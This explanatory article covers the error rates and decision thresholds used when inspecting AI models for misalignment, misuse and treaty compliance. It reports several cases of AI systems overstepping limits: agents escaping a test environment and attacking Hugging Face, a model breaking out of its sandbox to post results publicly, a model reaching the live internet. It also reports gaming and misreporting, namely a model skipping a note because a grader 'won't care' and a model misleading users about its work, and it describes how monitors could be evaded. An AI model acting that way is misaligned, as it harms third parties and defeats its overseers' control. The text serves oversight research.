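# Tolerable false-positive and false-negative rates for inspecting AI models

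## What does model inspection look for, and what counts as an error?

Model inspection means examining an AI model's internal workings, alone or together with its behaviour, to judge whether the model has some property. An inspector might look for a hidden goal, signs that the model is lying, or a capability that an international agreement forbids. A false positive is a flag on something harmless. A false negative, or miss, is a failure to flag something that is harmful, breaks a rule, or is misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend. For any given method, reducing one kind of error increases the other. How many of each a company or government can tolerate depends on the purpose of the inspection, the consequences of each error and how rare the bad cases are.

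### What there is to inspect

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents, consists mostly of weights, which are billions of numbers that are set during training and normally don't change while the model is in use. Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes through a series of layers. Each layer uses the numbers it receives to compute new ones. These intermediate numbers are called activations, and they change with every text. The final result is the model's behaviour, such as an answer to a question or a command to another program.

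Behaviour is the easiest of these to study, and studying it is often enough. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted hidden behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, in 56 models and trained the models not to confess. They then had an AI investigator try to identify the behaviours. The investigator did best with black-box tools, which use only a model's inputs and outputs. White-box tools, which read or alter activations, helped on some models but not others.

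A model may behave differently under test than in use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its language model Claude Opus 5 includes a warning about this from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body. When the institute showed the model real deployment data beside synthetic imitations, the model picked out the real data 95% of the time. A model that can recognise a test might behave well only during the test, and the institute could not rule this out.

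Activations give the inspector a second kind of evidence. In one exercise, Anthropic asked the model to audit a set of expenses and did not mention that anyone would grade the work. The model's visible reasoning pointed out that two overlapping rules would count one receipt twice, and it included a plan to add a note about the overlap. At the same moment, a tool that translates activations into short phrases produced "the grader likely won't care". The final report gave the double-counted total without a note. The translation could be mistaken, but a reader of the visible text alone would have had no reason to ask about a grader.

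Weights come into inspection mostly by way of the activations, since nobody can record activations without running the weights.

### From activations to a score

The most common white-box detector is the probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) built several in *Telling FIBS*, and their procedure shows the general method.

They began with 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a statement that the model has good reason to believe false. They ran these through the model they wanted to monitor and recorded its activations. For the simplest type, the linear probe, the record is a single list of numbers, h, taken at one layer and one token. Training then finds a multiplier for each number in the list, so that the weighted sum comes out high for falsehoods and low for honest statements. A standard function squeezes the sum into a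 score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here w is the list of multipliers and b is a constant. This method is called logistic regression. Larger probes read several layers and many tokens at once, but they also output a score.

Hollinsworth and colleagues often also append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", force the answer "Yes" and then "No", and take the difference between the two scores. This cancels any effect of the surrounding text that raises or lowers both scores.

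A detector produces a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that score counts as a flag. In one test, some AI agents had instructions to carry out a secret side task, and the researchers set the threshold so that 1% of harmless steps would exceed it. In an episode that they plot, the score crosses the threshold at the step where the agent turns to the side task.

Probes can also separate cases in which models give identical outputs. The same researchers tested a probe on two model organisms, which are models trained to have a known flaw so that people can test detectors on them. Both used the same words to deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one was lying. The probe told them apart with few errors.

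### Three uses and their units of judgement

Model inspection has three main uses, each of which assesses something different. An alignment audit assesses a model, usually before its developer releases it. A misuse filter assesses an exchange between a user and a model as it happens. Anthropic's products respond to a flag by either ending the conversation or switching it to a less capable model. A treaty inspection assesses what a state has declared about a model.

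| Use | Unit judged | Bad case | False positive | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment audit | A model | The model is misaligned | An aligned model gets a flag | A misaligned model passes |
| Misuse filter | An exchange | The user seeks harmful help | A legitimate request meets a block (over-refusal) | Harmful help reaches the user |
| Treaty inspection | A state's declaration about a model | The declaration is false, or the model it describes breaks the rules | A compliant state faces an accusation | A violation passes as compliance |

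The treaty row covers only part of AI treaty verification, because much of what has been proposed examines chips and data centres and never looks inside a model. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) proposes special-purpose hardware in data centres and a jointly verified facility for confidential computations. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp et al., 2025) describes schemes that rely on chips, devices attached to them, and personnel. Model inspection is needed when a state has declared a model and must show that it has a required property, such as a low enough score on a test of dangerous capabilities. To protect trade secrets, such a check might release only "pass" or "fail". The parties would then have to agree on the threshold beforehand, since nobody could see the score afterwards and dispute it.

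People have to agree on what the bad case is before they can count errors in any row of the table. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a scientific review of lie-detector tests, describes a US Department of Energy programme that screened staff for espionage and sabotage. Among the first 2,000 people, 85 showed a suspicious response. All 85 admitted to some minor lapse, and the department cleared them. Some officials took this as proof of the test's accuracy. If the test was meant to find serious breaches, all 85 were false positives, unless one of them was hiding something worse. If it was meant to find any lapse at all, the 85 were correct flags, but the test had probably missed most of the other 1,915, because, according to officials, almost everyone with a security clearance has committed some small infraction.

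AI inspection has the same problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their probes to detect statements that a model believes to be false, and deliberately left out statements that are true but misleading. An auditor who uses such a probe to look for deception in general would count undetected misleading statements as misses, but its designers would not. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, found that probes matched to a particular type of deception have more potential than one universal probe, and they advise organisations to define the specific threat first. What counts as an error is also disputed for misuse filters. Anthropic lets Claude Opus 5 search for security holes in source code but blocks the same search in compiled programs, because attackers do more of the latter. The filter follows this rule correctly when it stops an engineer from checking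 her own company's compiled program, but she would see it as refusing a legitimate request.

### How to count the errors

Suppose an inspector uses a detector to examine 10,000 cases, of which 10 are bad. The detector flags 1% of the harmless cases and misses 10% of the bad ones.

| | Bad cases | Harmless cases | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 9 | about 100 | about 109 |
| No flag | 1 | about 9,890 | about 9,891 |
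| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of bad cases among all cases before any test, here 10 in 10,000, or 0.1%. The false-positive rate, known in arms-control texts as the false-alarm probability, is the share of harmless cases that get flagged, here 100 in 9,990, or about 1%. The miss rate is the share of bad cases that don't get flagged, here 1 in 10. The detection probability is one minus the miss rate.

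About 92% of the flags in this table are wrong, although the false-positive rate is only 1%. Readers often confuse the two figures. The detector raises nine true flags and about 100 false ones, so a flagged case has roughly an 8% chance of being bad. This chance is the posterior probability, and it depends on the base rate as much as on the detector. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because the detector is right in 99% of cases and one that never flagged anything would be right in 99.9%.

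The National Research Council gave a similar example for a lie detector somewhat more accurate than any it thought realistic. If 10,000 criminal suspects took the test and half were guilty, it would flag 4,800 people, of whom 4,000 would be guilty. At the same threshold, testing 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, would flag 1,606 people, of whom 8 would be spies.

An agency that finds this many false positives intolerable can move the threshold. In the National Research Council's figures, a stricter threshold cuts the number of loyal employees under suspicion from 1,598 to 39, but also cuts the number of spies caught from 8 to 2. Moving the threshold exchanges one error for the other without changing the test itself, which is why the reviewers insist that thresholds are policy choices and not scientific findings. Decision theory gives a formula for the best threshold, based on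 the base rate and how harmful each error is.

Researchers who want to compare detectors without choosing a threshold usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection probability against the false-positive rate as the threshold varies. The area under it equals the probability that the detector scores a random bad case above a random harmless one. A detector that guesses at random scores 0.5, and a perfect one scores 1. Nearly all of the area lies at false-positive rates that no one would accept in practice, so a detector can have an excellent AUROC and still do badly at the low false-positive rates where someone would want to use it.

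A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many bad runs when the false-positive rate is kept low. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for deception by AI agents, a probe for falsification had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of the bad runs at a 2% false-positive rate but only 18.9% at 1%, so halving the false-positive rate reduced the number caught by about two-thirds. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) uses AUROC as its main measure because it studies how models represent lies, and it acknowledges that a lie detector in real use would need strict limits on false positives. AUROC is a reasonable choice for that question, but a developer deciding whether to switch a detector on needs the two error rates at a stated threshold.

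Some tests measure only one of the two errors. In the benchmark of Sheshadri and colleagues, every target model has a planted behaviour, and the investigator gets ten guesses at what it is. The share of successful audits therefore corresponds to one minus a miss rate. The benchmark includes no clean models, so it can't measure a false-positive rate.

### The same percentage at different scales

Take the rates from the table, 1% and 10%, and apply them to each use in turn.

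A misuse filter on a popular chatbot may check millions of exchanges a day. If one exchange in a thousand is harmful, a filter with a 1% false-positive rate and a 10% false-negative rate blocks about 10,000 legitimate requests per million exchanges and lets about 100 harmful ones through. Both errors occur daily, users complain about blocked requests, and the operator can adjust the threshold and see the effect.

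A developer that releases ten models a year and audits each one once would wrongly flag an aligned model only about once in ten years. But the 10% miss rate applies to each misaligned model, and there may be only one in that decade, so there is no long series of cases over which the misses would average out.

Auditors can also misread an error rate by applying it to the wrong unit. A probe scores a step or a transcript, but the auditor has to judge a whole model. Anthropic's automated behavioural audit ran about 3,200 investigations per model. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of investigations, a perfectly aligned model would receive about 32 flags, and an auditor who treated any flag as proof of misalignment would fail it. Readers can make the same mistake with published rates. In *AgentDecept*, the 2% is a share of single turns, while the 56.8% is a share of whole runs. If false flags were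 independent, an honest run of 50 turns would have a 64% chance of at least one.

The numbers are smaller still for states. Suppose nine states each undergo one inspection a year and all of them comply. At a 1% false-positive rate, the chance of at least one false accusation within ten years is about 60%, again if the errors are independent. They may well not be, because a harmless peculiarity in a state's model that sets off the test one year will probably set it off the next. Repeating the same test will then not show that the state is complying.

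## How do costs and base rates set a detection threshold?

The best threshold minimizes the expected cost of errors. Peterson, Birdsall and Fox worked out the theory in 1954 for detecting electronic signals in noise, and Green and Swets brought it into psychology with a 1966 textbook. Computer scientists later applied the same reasoning to classifiers that learn from data, and Elkan (2001) derived the threshold for them in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

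### The probability at which a flag pays

Suppose an inspector has seen a score and puts the posterior probability that the case is bad at p. Let C_FP be the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a miss. If the inspector flags the case, it is harmless with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If the inspector passes it, the expected cost is p × C_FN. Flagging is at least as cheap as passing when

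(1 − p) × C_FP ≤ p × C_FN

and solving for p gives the rule:

flag when p ≥ C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

If the two errors cost the same, the inspector should flag any case that is more likely bad than harmless. If a miss costs 99 times as much as a false positive, the inspector should flag any case with more than a 1% chance of being bad, including some that are almost certainly harmless. Elkan's example is a bank that sensibly declines a large card payment even though it is probably legitimate.

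The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two costs, so it is enough to estimate how many false positives are as bad as one miss. Medicine sometimes has a natural unit for this comparison. A screening example in the National Academies' *Appendix D* assumes that detecting a cancer early gains a patient 0.5 years of life and that a false positive takes away 0.05 years. A miss is then as bad as ten false positives, and the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. It is much harder to say how many false positives would be as bad as one AI catastrophe.

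The costs of a false positive and a miss are each measured relative to the correct decision. Suppose that any flag delays a model's release, at cost D, and that releasing a misaligned model does harm K. Correct flags also cause the delay, so a miss costs K − D more than a correct flag. The threshold is therefore D / K. Ignoring the delay after correct flags would instead give D / (D + K), which is almost the same if K is much larger than D, but not if the two errors have similar costs.

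The costs can also vary from case to case. In Elkan's payment example, declining a fraudulent payment gains the bank $20, declining a legitimate one loses it $20, approving a legitimate one earns it 2% of the amount, and approving a fraudulent one loses it the whole amount. With these figures, the bank should decline a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15%, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2%. A misuse filter could likewise use a lower threshold for questions about nerve agents than for questions about picking locks.

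### From the probability to the score

Bayes' rule turns a detector's score x into a posterior probability. It is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the probability that a case is bad divided by the probability that it is harmless:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds come from the base rate π and equal π / (1 − π). The likelihood ratio is the probability of the score x among bad cases divided by its probability among harmless ones. If it is 20, bad cases produce this score 20 times as often as harmless cases do. Combining this with the cost rule gives:

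flag when likelihood ratio ≥ β, where β = [(1 − π) / π] × [C_FP / C_FN]

When bad cases are rare, the first factor raises the threshold, so the inspector needs stronger evidence to flag a model. When misses would do serious harm, the second factor lowers it. Landy points out in *Signal Detection Theory* that the two factors pull in opposite directions for an airport baggage screener, who almost never sees a bomb but must not let one through. In experiments, people usually move their threshold in the right direction when base rates or payoffs change, but not as far as the formula requires. This is a reason to calculate the threshold rather than rely on an auditor's intuition about the scores.

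No other rule using the same evidence has a lower expected cost than flagging every case whose score has a likelihood ratio of at least β. Each score can be considered separately, because flagging cases with one score doesn't change the expected cost at the others. Flagging the cases with a given score catches some bad ones and also flags some harmless ones. This is worthwhile exactly when the likelihood ratio at that score is at least β.

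Bayes' rule also matters when a detector's training data contain a far higher share of bad cases than real use does. Suppose a probe trained on a half-and-half mixture, like those of Hollinsworth and colleagues, gives a transcript a score of 0.99, and that this is an accurate probability for that mixture. The odds that the transcript is bad are then 99 to 1. If only one transcript in a thousand is bad in real use, the odds fall to 99 to 999, a probability of about 9%. Elkan proved the general formula for this correction. It assumes that only the proportions change and that bad cases in use look like bad cases in training, which may well not hold for AI models.

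### The slope of the ROC curve

The same rule has a geometric form. Every threshold is a point on the ROC curve, and the expected cost per case at that point is

π × C_FN × (miss rate) + (1 − π) × C_FP × (false-positive rate)

All combinations with the same expected cost lie on a straight line with slope β. *Decisions Part 2* (mkffl, 2021), a blog post on decision theory, calls these isocost lines. Lines nearer the top left corner have lower costs, so the best threshold is where the curve touches the highest line it can reach. The curve's slope at that point is also β.

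The slope, β, is how many percentage points detection must rise to justify one more percentage point of false positives. If β is 10, the inspector should accept that extra point only if detection rises by at least ten points. If β is 0.01, a rise of a hundredth of a point is enough.

*Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) uses illustrative figures for breast cancer to show the tradeoff between detection and false positives. If doctors act whenever the probability of cancer is above 5%, they find 80% of cancers and alarm 20% of healthy women. If they act above 2%, they find 95% and alarm 50%. Lowering the threshold raises detection by 15 percentage points and false positives by 30.

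Whether the lower threshold is worthwhile depends on the base rate. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 women have cancer. The lower threshold finds 7.5 more cancers and gives 285 more healthy women a false alarm, so it is worthwhile if missing a cancer is at least 38 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 5 in 1,000 have cancer, missing one must be at least about 400 times as bad.

### One detector, three uses

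Now take a single detector and put it to each of the three uses. Its scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, with mean 0 for harmless cases and mean 3 for bad ones. At a score of x, the logarithm of the likelihood ratio is 3x − 4.5. Setting this equal to ln β and solving for x gives the threshold:

x = 1.5 + (ln β) / 3

This is a special case of a formula that Landy derives for any distance between the means. Without the second term, the threshold would lie halfway between the two groups.

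The base rates and cost ratios below are invented.

| | Alignment audit | Misuse filter | Treaty inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 1% | 1 in 100,000 | 10% |
| Relative costs | A miss costs 10,000 false positives | A miss costs 10,000 false positives | A false accusation costs 10 misses |
| Flag if the posterior probability is at least | 0.01% | 0.01% | 91% |
| β | 0.0099 | 10 | 90 |
| Score threshold | −0.04 | 2.27 | 3.00 |
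| False-positive rate | 52% | 1.2% | 0.13% |
| Miss rate | 0.12% | 23% | 50% |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.9% | 0.07% | 98% |

The audit and the filter have the same cost ratio and therefore the same probability threshold. Their error rates differ only because their base rates differ. Before any test, a model in the audit has a 1% chance of being misaligned, which is already a hundred times the threshold. The auditor should therefore flag every model by default and clear one only if its score is at least 101 times as likely to come from an aligned model as from a misaligned one. An exchange in the misuse filter starts at a tenth of the threshold, so the filter should flag it only if its score raises the probability of misuse at least tenfold.

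With these inputs, a test that flags half of all aligned models is still useful. Measured in units of one false positive, the average cost per model is 100 if every model is released without a test, 0.99 if every model is flagged, and 0.63 if the detector is used. The saving over flagging every model comes from clearing the 48% of aligned models that look most clearly harmless. Flagging so many models makes sense only if a flag leads to a low-cost response, such as a second examination. If a flag meant cancelling the release, a false positive would cost far more, and a false negative would no longer cost 10,000 times as much. Swets and colleagues note that an organisation with several possible responses can set two or three thresholds on the same probability, one for each response.

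With these figures, the filter would block about 11,700 legitimate exchanges out of a million and catch roughly eight of the ten harmful ones. The treaty inspector would miss half of all violations but could be fairly confident in an accusation, because 98% of flags would be correct at a base rate of 10%.

*Post-tuning the decision threshold for cost-sensitive learning*, from the developers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, warns that the usual default threshold, a probability of 0.5, is most likely not the best one for the task. An alignment auditor who ignored costs and kept that default would set the score threshold at 3.03 and miss 51% of misaligned models. The expected cost would be about 80 times as high as at the best threshold.

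### What happens if the cost ratio is wrong by a factor of ten?

Nobody knows these cost ratios precisely, and each tenfold error in a ratio moves the score threshold by (ln 10) / 3, or about 0.77.

| Use | Relative costs | Score threshold | False-positive rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment audit | A miss costs 1,000 false positives | 0.73 | 23% | 1.2% |
| | A miss costs 10,000 | −0.04 | 52% | 0.12% |
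| | A miss costs 100,000 | −0.81 | 79% | 0.007% |
| Misuse filter | A miss costs 1,000 false positives | 3.04 | 0.12% | 51% |
| | A miss costs 10,000 | 2.27 | 1.2% | 23% |
| | A miss costs 100,000 | 1.50 | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Treaty inspection | A false accusation costs 1 miss | 2.23 | 1.3% | 22% |
| | A false accusation costs 10 | 3.00 | 0.13% | 50% |
| | A false accusation costs 100 | 3.77 | 0.008% | 78% |

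Changing the assumed ratio of the cost of a miss to the cost of a false positive often changes the error rates by a factor of ten. The expected cost changes less, and whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate the ratio depends on the use. If the true ratio in the audit is 10,000, assuming 100,000 raises the expected cost about 25% above the minimum, while assuming 1,000 raises it to about 2.2 times the minimum. In the misuse filter, overestimating the cost of a miss is the worse mistake, because the extra false positives fall on a very large number of harmless exchanges.

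In the treaty case, if a false accusation is as bad as ten misses but the inspectors treat the two errors as equally bad, their expected cost is 2.2 times the minimum. It is also higher than the expected cost of never inspecting, at least if inspections have no deterrent value.

When bad cases are rare, overestimating their base rate tenfold moves the threshold almost as far as overestimating the cost of a miss tenfold, because the formula for β multiplies the two together. People who disagree about the threshold therefore need to know whether they disagree about how common misalignment is or about how much harm it would do.

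Such disagreements matter less with better detectors. If the two means were 5 apart instead of 3, the alignment auditor would wrongly flag only 5.7% of aligned models and miss 0.03% of misaligned ones. If they were 1 apart, the best policy would be to flag almost every model, so the test would not be worth running.

Real detectors may not behave like this one. The falsification probe in *AgentDecept* has a similar AUROC, with both at about 0.98. At a 1% false-positive rate, this detector would catch 75% of bad cases, but the probe caught 18.9% of bad runs, with its false positives counted per turn. Assuming normally distributed scores makes the calculation easy, but an inspector needs to measure the real distribution near the threshold.

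If scores vary much more among bad cases than among harmless ones, bad cases can be more common at both ends of the scale. Landy shows that the best policy is then to flag both very high and very low scores rather than use a single threshold. This could apply to misaligned models, which may be unusual in more than one way.

### Rules for unknown costs or base rates

An inspector who cannot fill in the formula has two well-known alternatives. One is the Neyman-Pearson rule, which caps one error rate and makes the other as small as possible. The result is again a threshold on the likelihood ratio, but the cap determines the threshold, and the calculation uses neither costs nor base rates.

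Capping false positives at 1% puts the example detector's threshold at 2.33 and its miss rate at 25%. Tightening the cap to 0.1% raises the miss rate to 54%. The inspector could instead cap misses at 0.1%, but would then flag 54% of harmless cases.

A cap on false positives is easier to apply than a cap on misses because the inspector can set the threshold using only the scores of harmless cases, which are usually plentiful. Hollinsworth and colleagues set their threshold this way. A cap on misses requires a realistic sample of bad cases, and nobody has a large enough collection of naturally misaligned models.

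The rule suits parties who can agree on a limit but not on costs. States might agree that false accusations must not exceed one in a thousand, even if they never settle how bad a missed violation would be. The rule also suits a company that has promised its customers a maximum rate of wrongful blocks.

Any cap still corresponds to some cost ratio once the base rate is known. For the misuse filter, the 1% cap is the best choice if a miss is about 8,400 times as bad as a false positive, which is close to the ratio assumed above. For the alignment audit, the same cap is best only if a miss is about eight times as bad. A developer that applied its misuse filter's 1% cap to model audits would therefore be acting as if releasing a misaligned model were only about eight times as bad as wrongly flagging an aligned one.

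The other alternative is the minimax rule, for an inspector who can compare the costs but has no idea of the base rate. This inspector chooses the threshold whose expected cost is lowest in the worst case. For any fixed threshold, the worst case is either that every case is bad or that every case is harmless. The inspector therefore balances the two:

C_FN × (miss rate) = C_FP × (false-positive rate)

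At this threshold the expected cost is the same whatever the base rate turns out to be.

If a miss is as bad as 10,000 false positives, the minimax threshold for the example detector is about −0.78. At that threshold, the detector wrongly flags 78% of harmless cases and misses 0.008% of bad ones. An inspector who believed 8.6% of cases were bad would choose the same threshold.

For the alignment audit, the minimax threshold protects against a wrong base rate for a modest increase in expected cost. If the base rate really is 1%, the expected cost is 24% higher than with the best threshold. If the base rate is 20%, an auditor who had assumed 1% would face an expected cost about 3.6 times as high as under minimax. The same threshold would be unsuitable for the misuse filter. It would block 78% of legitimate requests and cost over 20 times the minimum, to guard against a base rate that the operator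 can rule out by reading a sample of traffic.

In the treaty inspection, where a false accusation is as bad as ten misses, the minimax threshold is about 2.09 and the detector wrongly flags 1.8% of compliant states. This is more than ten times the false-positive rate in the first table, because the worst case assumes that almost two-thirds of states cheat. Minimax therefore does not always keep false accusations rare, and diplomats who care most about avoiding them would do better with a cap on the false-positive rate. Pure minimax is also extreme because it treats every base rate as possible. If an auditor is sure that between 0.1% and 5% of models are misaligned, the worst case is 5%, and planning for it means flagging about 72% of aligned models.

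Both rules treat the base rate as independent of the inspection. Under a treaty, inspection may lower the base rate, because states that expect to be caught may decide not to cheat.

### Should the costs go into the training?

Developers often account for how much worse one kind of error is than the other when they train the detector, as well as after it produces its score. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false positive, they penalize errors on bad cases 99 times as heavily as errors on good ones during training, hoping the detector will learn which errors matter most.

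In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) tested this practice in two applications. They used a deep neural network to diagnose diseases from chest X-rays, and a vision transformer, another kind of neural network, to classify small photographs from two standard datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In each test they gave one class, such as pneumonia or cats, 99 times the weight of any other.

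They then compared two procedures, running each five times. The first, weighted training, used the 99-to-1 penalties from the start. The second trained the network with ordinary penalties, then adjusted its probabilities with a formula containing the same weights. They judged both by the weighted penalty, which is what weighted training tries to minimise.

| Emphasised class | Penalty after weighted training | Penalty after neutral training and adjustment | Reduction in penalty | Improvement in final decisions |
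|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | none |
| Infiltration (fluid or other matter in the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | none |
| Cats, CIFAR-10 | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27% | 0.1% |
| Maple trees, CIFAR-100 | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15% | 0.9% |

Neutral training followed by adjustment had the lower average penalty in every test. In every test except infiltration, its worst run beat the best run of weighted training. The last column matters more to an inspector because it measures decisions rather than the probabilities behind them. The gains there are small and sometimes zero, as expected, because a change in probability affects a decision only if it moves the probability across the threshold.

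Autor and colleagues' explanation is that a network must both learn how cases differ and choose an answer. Weighting improves the choice but can weaken the learning. For example, with two classes weighted 99 to 1, a network that estimates the probability of pneumonia as q should output 99q / (99q + 1 − q), which is 92% when q is 10% and 99% when q is 50%. Over most of the range, the network outputs nearly the same number whatever the X-ray shows, so it gains little by learning to tell a 10% case from a 50% case.

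This evidence comes from a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, and neither of its applications involves a probe or a language model. By the paper's reasoning, weighted training might still do better on tasks where early learning is very easy, because it gives a stronger incentive to learn at extreme probabilities. Costs also still need to be taken into account, since weighted training did much better on the weighted penalty than neutral training without any adjustment.

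Elkan had given the same advice in 2001 on weaker grounds. He argued that changing the mix of training examples made little difference to the standard methods of the time, so developers might as well train on the data as they were and apply the costs afterwards. By his formula, a developer who discarded data to build a cost ratio of 10,000 into a classifier with a default threshold of 0.5 would have to throw away 9,999 of every 10,000 harmless examples.

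In model inspection, neutral training also lets one detector serve several purposes. A developer can use the same deception probe to audit models and to monitor conversations, with a different threshold for each. It can also change a threshold without retraining the probe when its view of the costs changes.

The adjustment works only if the detector's probabilities are accurate. Elkan discusses a type of classifier that usually ranks cases in the right order but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1. For such a detector, he recommends finding the threshold by experiment, as the score at which the actual share of bad cases equals C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN). With the alignment ratio used above, that is the score at which one model in 10,001 is misaligned, and no developer has nearly enough models to find it.

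## How should a missed misaligned model be weighed against a false alarm?

The alignment auditor's cost ratio of 10,000 was invented, and nobody has a measured one to replace it. In 2026, OpenAI repeatedly found its AI agents doing things they had no permission to do and stopped work on its models in response, which gives some idea of how much harm a missed misaligned model and a false alarm can each do.

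### What could a misaligned model do?

The harm from missing a misaligned model depends largely on what the model can access. A chatbot that only produces text can mislead its users, and if it has millions of them, even a slight tendency to do so affects many people. But someone usually has to act on the text before it does damage outside the conversation, and the developer can withdraw the model after noticing the problem.

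An agent that can run code and use the internet doesn't need anyone to act for it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, were communicating on an unsanctioned message board. The agents sent over 70,000 messages and files, and 700 of the agents took part in the attack.

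Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* also reports that OpenAI's agents broke into Australia's Medicare system and a German coding forum, and posted users' images to photo-sharing sites in more than 50 instances. By late October, OpenAI had informed more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

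A model that a developer uses for its own AI research could do more lasting damage. It might write the code that trains its successors, run the experiments that test them and maintain the tools that monitor them. If it were misaligned, it could weaken those tests or pass its aims on to later models, making every later inspection less reliable. This harm is still hypothetical, but METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a flaw in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, though The Straits Times reports that the two organisations have not verified this.

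The Hugging Face attack happened during testing, so an audit just before release would have come too late to prevent it. A developer that wants to avoid such harm has to inspect a model before giving it tools, even for use inside the company.

### Harm that nobody can undo

Withdrawing a model or changing a password ends some kinds of harm, but other harm is permanent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a minor example of permanent harm. An internal model was working on a public competition to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's chat system. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other competitors had already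 read it, and six later record-setting entries cite it.

In this case, the only loss was a training technique. If an agent published patient records or a model's weights, deleting the post would be just as ineffective, and the consequences could be far worse.

One reason irreversibility favours flagging is that it makes a miss more harmful. Under the release rule derived earlier, a model is flagged when the probability of misalignment is at least D / K, where D is the harm from delay and K is the harm from releasing a misaligned model. K should include only the harm the developer cannot repair. Suppose delay does 1 unit of harm and a misaligned model would do 10,000 units if nobody corrected it. The threshold is 0.01% if none of that harm can be undone, but 1% if withdrawing the model would undo 99% of it, because K is then only 100.

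The other reason is that a developer can release a delayed model later but can't undo a permanent harm. Waiting only helps if the developer learns something in the meantime, and investigations can fail. If an investigation recognises only half of the misaligned models it examines, and the developer releases the other half, a flag prevents only half of the harm, so both thresholds double, to 0.02% and 2%.

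Delaying a model's release can also do permanent harm. If the model would have helped researchers find a treatment sooner, some patients may die waiting for it. Irreversibility therefore favors flagging a model only to the extent that the harm from releasing it is harder to undo than the harm from holding it back.

### What it costs to act on an alarm

In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned run remained on hold. The company was responding to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might have hacking abilities that OpenAI's own policy classes as critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gives no sum. Forlini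 (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that outside experts estimated the cost of the computing power used to investigate the attack at $4 million to $15 million.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring, which now uses about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitors. The monitoring uses this computing power even if it never raises an alarm, so the expense comes from inspection rather than from false alarms. It affects whether the monitoring is worth having, but not where to set the threshold.

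Another pause began after an incident on September 20. A model in training was supposed to search only an offline copy of the web, but it found a gap in the network restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. It sent at least 20 queries, including "What is the capital of France", according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI AI agent breaches internet-free sandbox, sends 20 web queries*. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed. The run continued for another two and a half hours before someone stopped it by hand, and during that time the correct alert did no more good than a miss would have.

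OpenAI then paused all training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It abandoned the training run of the model involved and planned a new one, even though the reward signal had correctly penalised the behaviour. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026), the company explained that its safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough, had assumed the model could not reach the live internet. Training resumed on October 1, after 11 days.

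In late September, OpenAI also cancelled the October release of a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its results in alignment tests. OpenAI treats this as separate from the training pause, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. The new model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and was less likely to leave hard tasks unfinished. But it sometimes misled users about what it had done, and sometimes used outside tools in potentially risky ways without asking. "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off," said Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The company intends to build later models on the same base model, so the cancellation did not waste all the work.

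Nobody has shown that any of these alarms was false. Both pauses followed things that agents had done. The evidence against GPT-6.1 Astra came from internal tests, and outsiders can't tell whether the model would have caused serious harm. Reports from late October give further support to the September pause. While training was stopped, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, and that OpenAI made repairs before resuming training.

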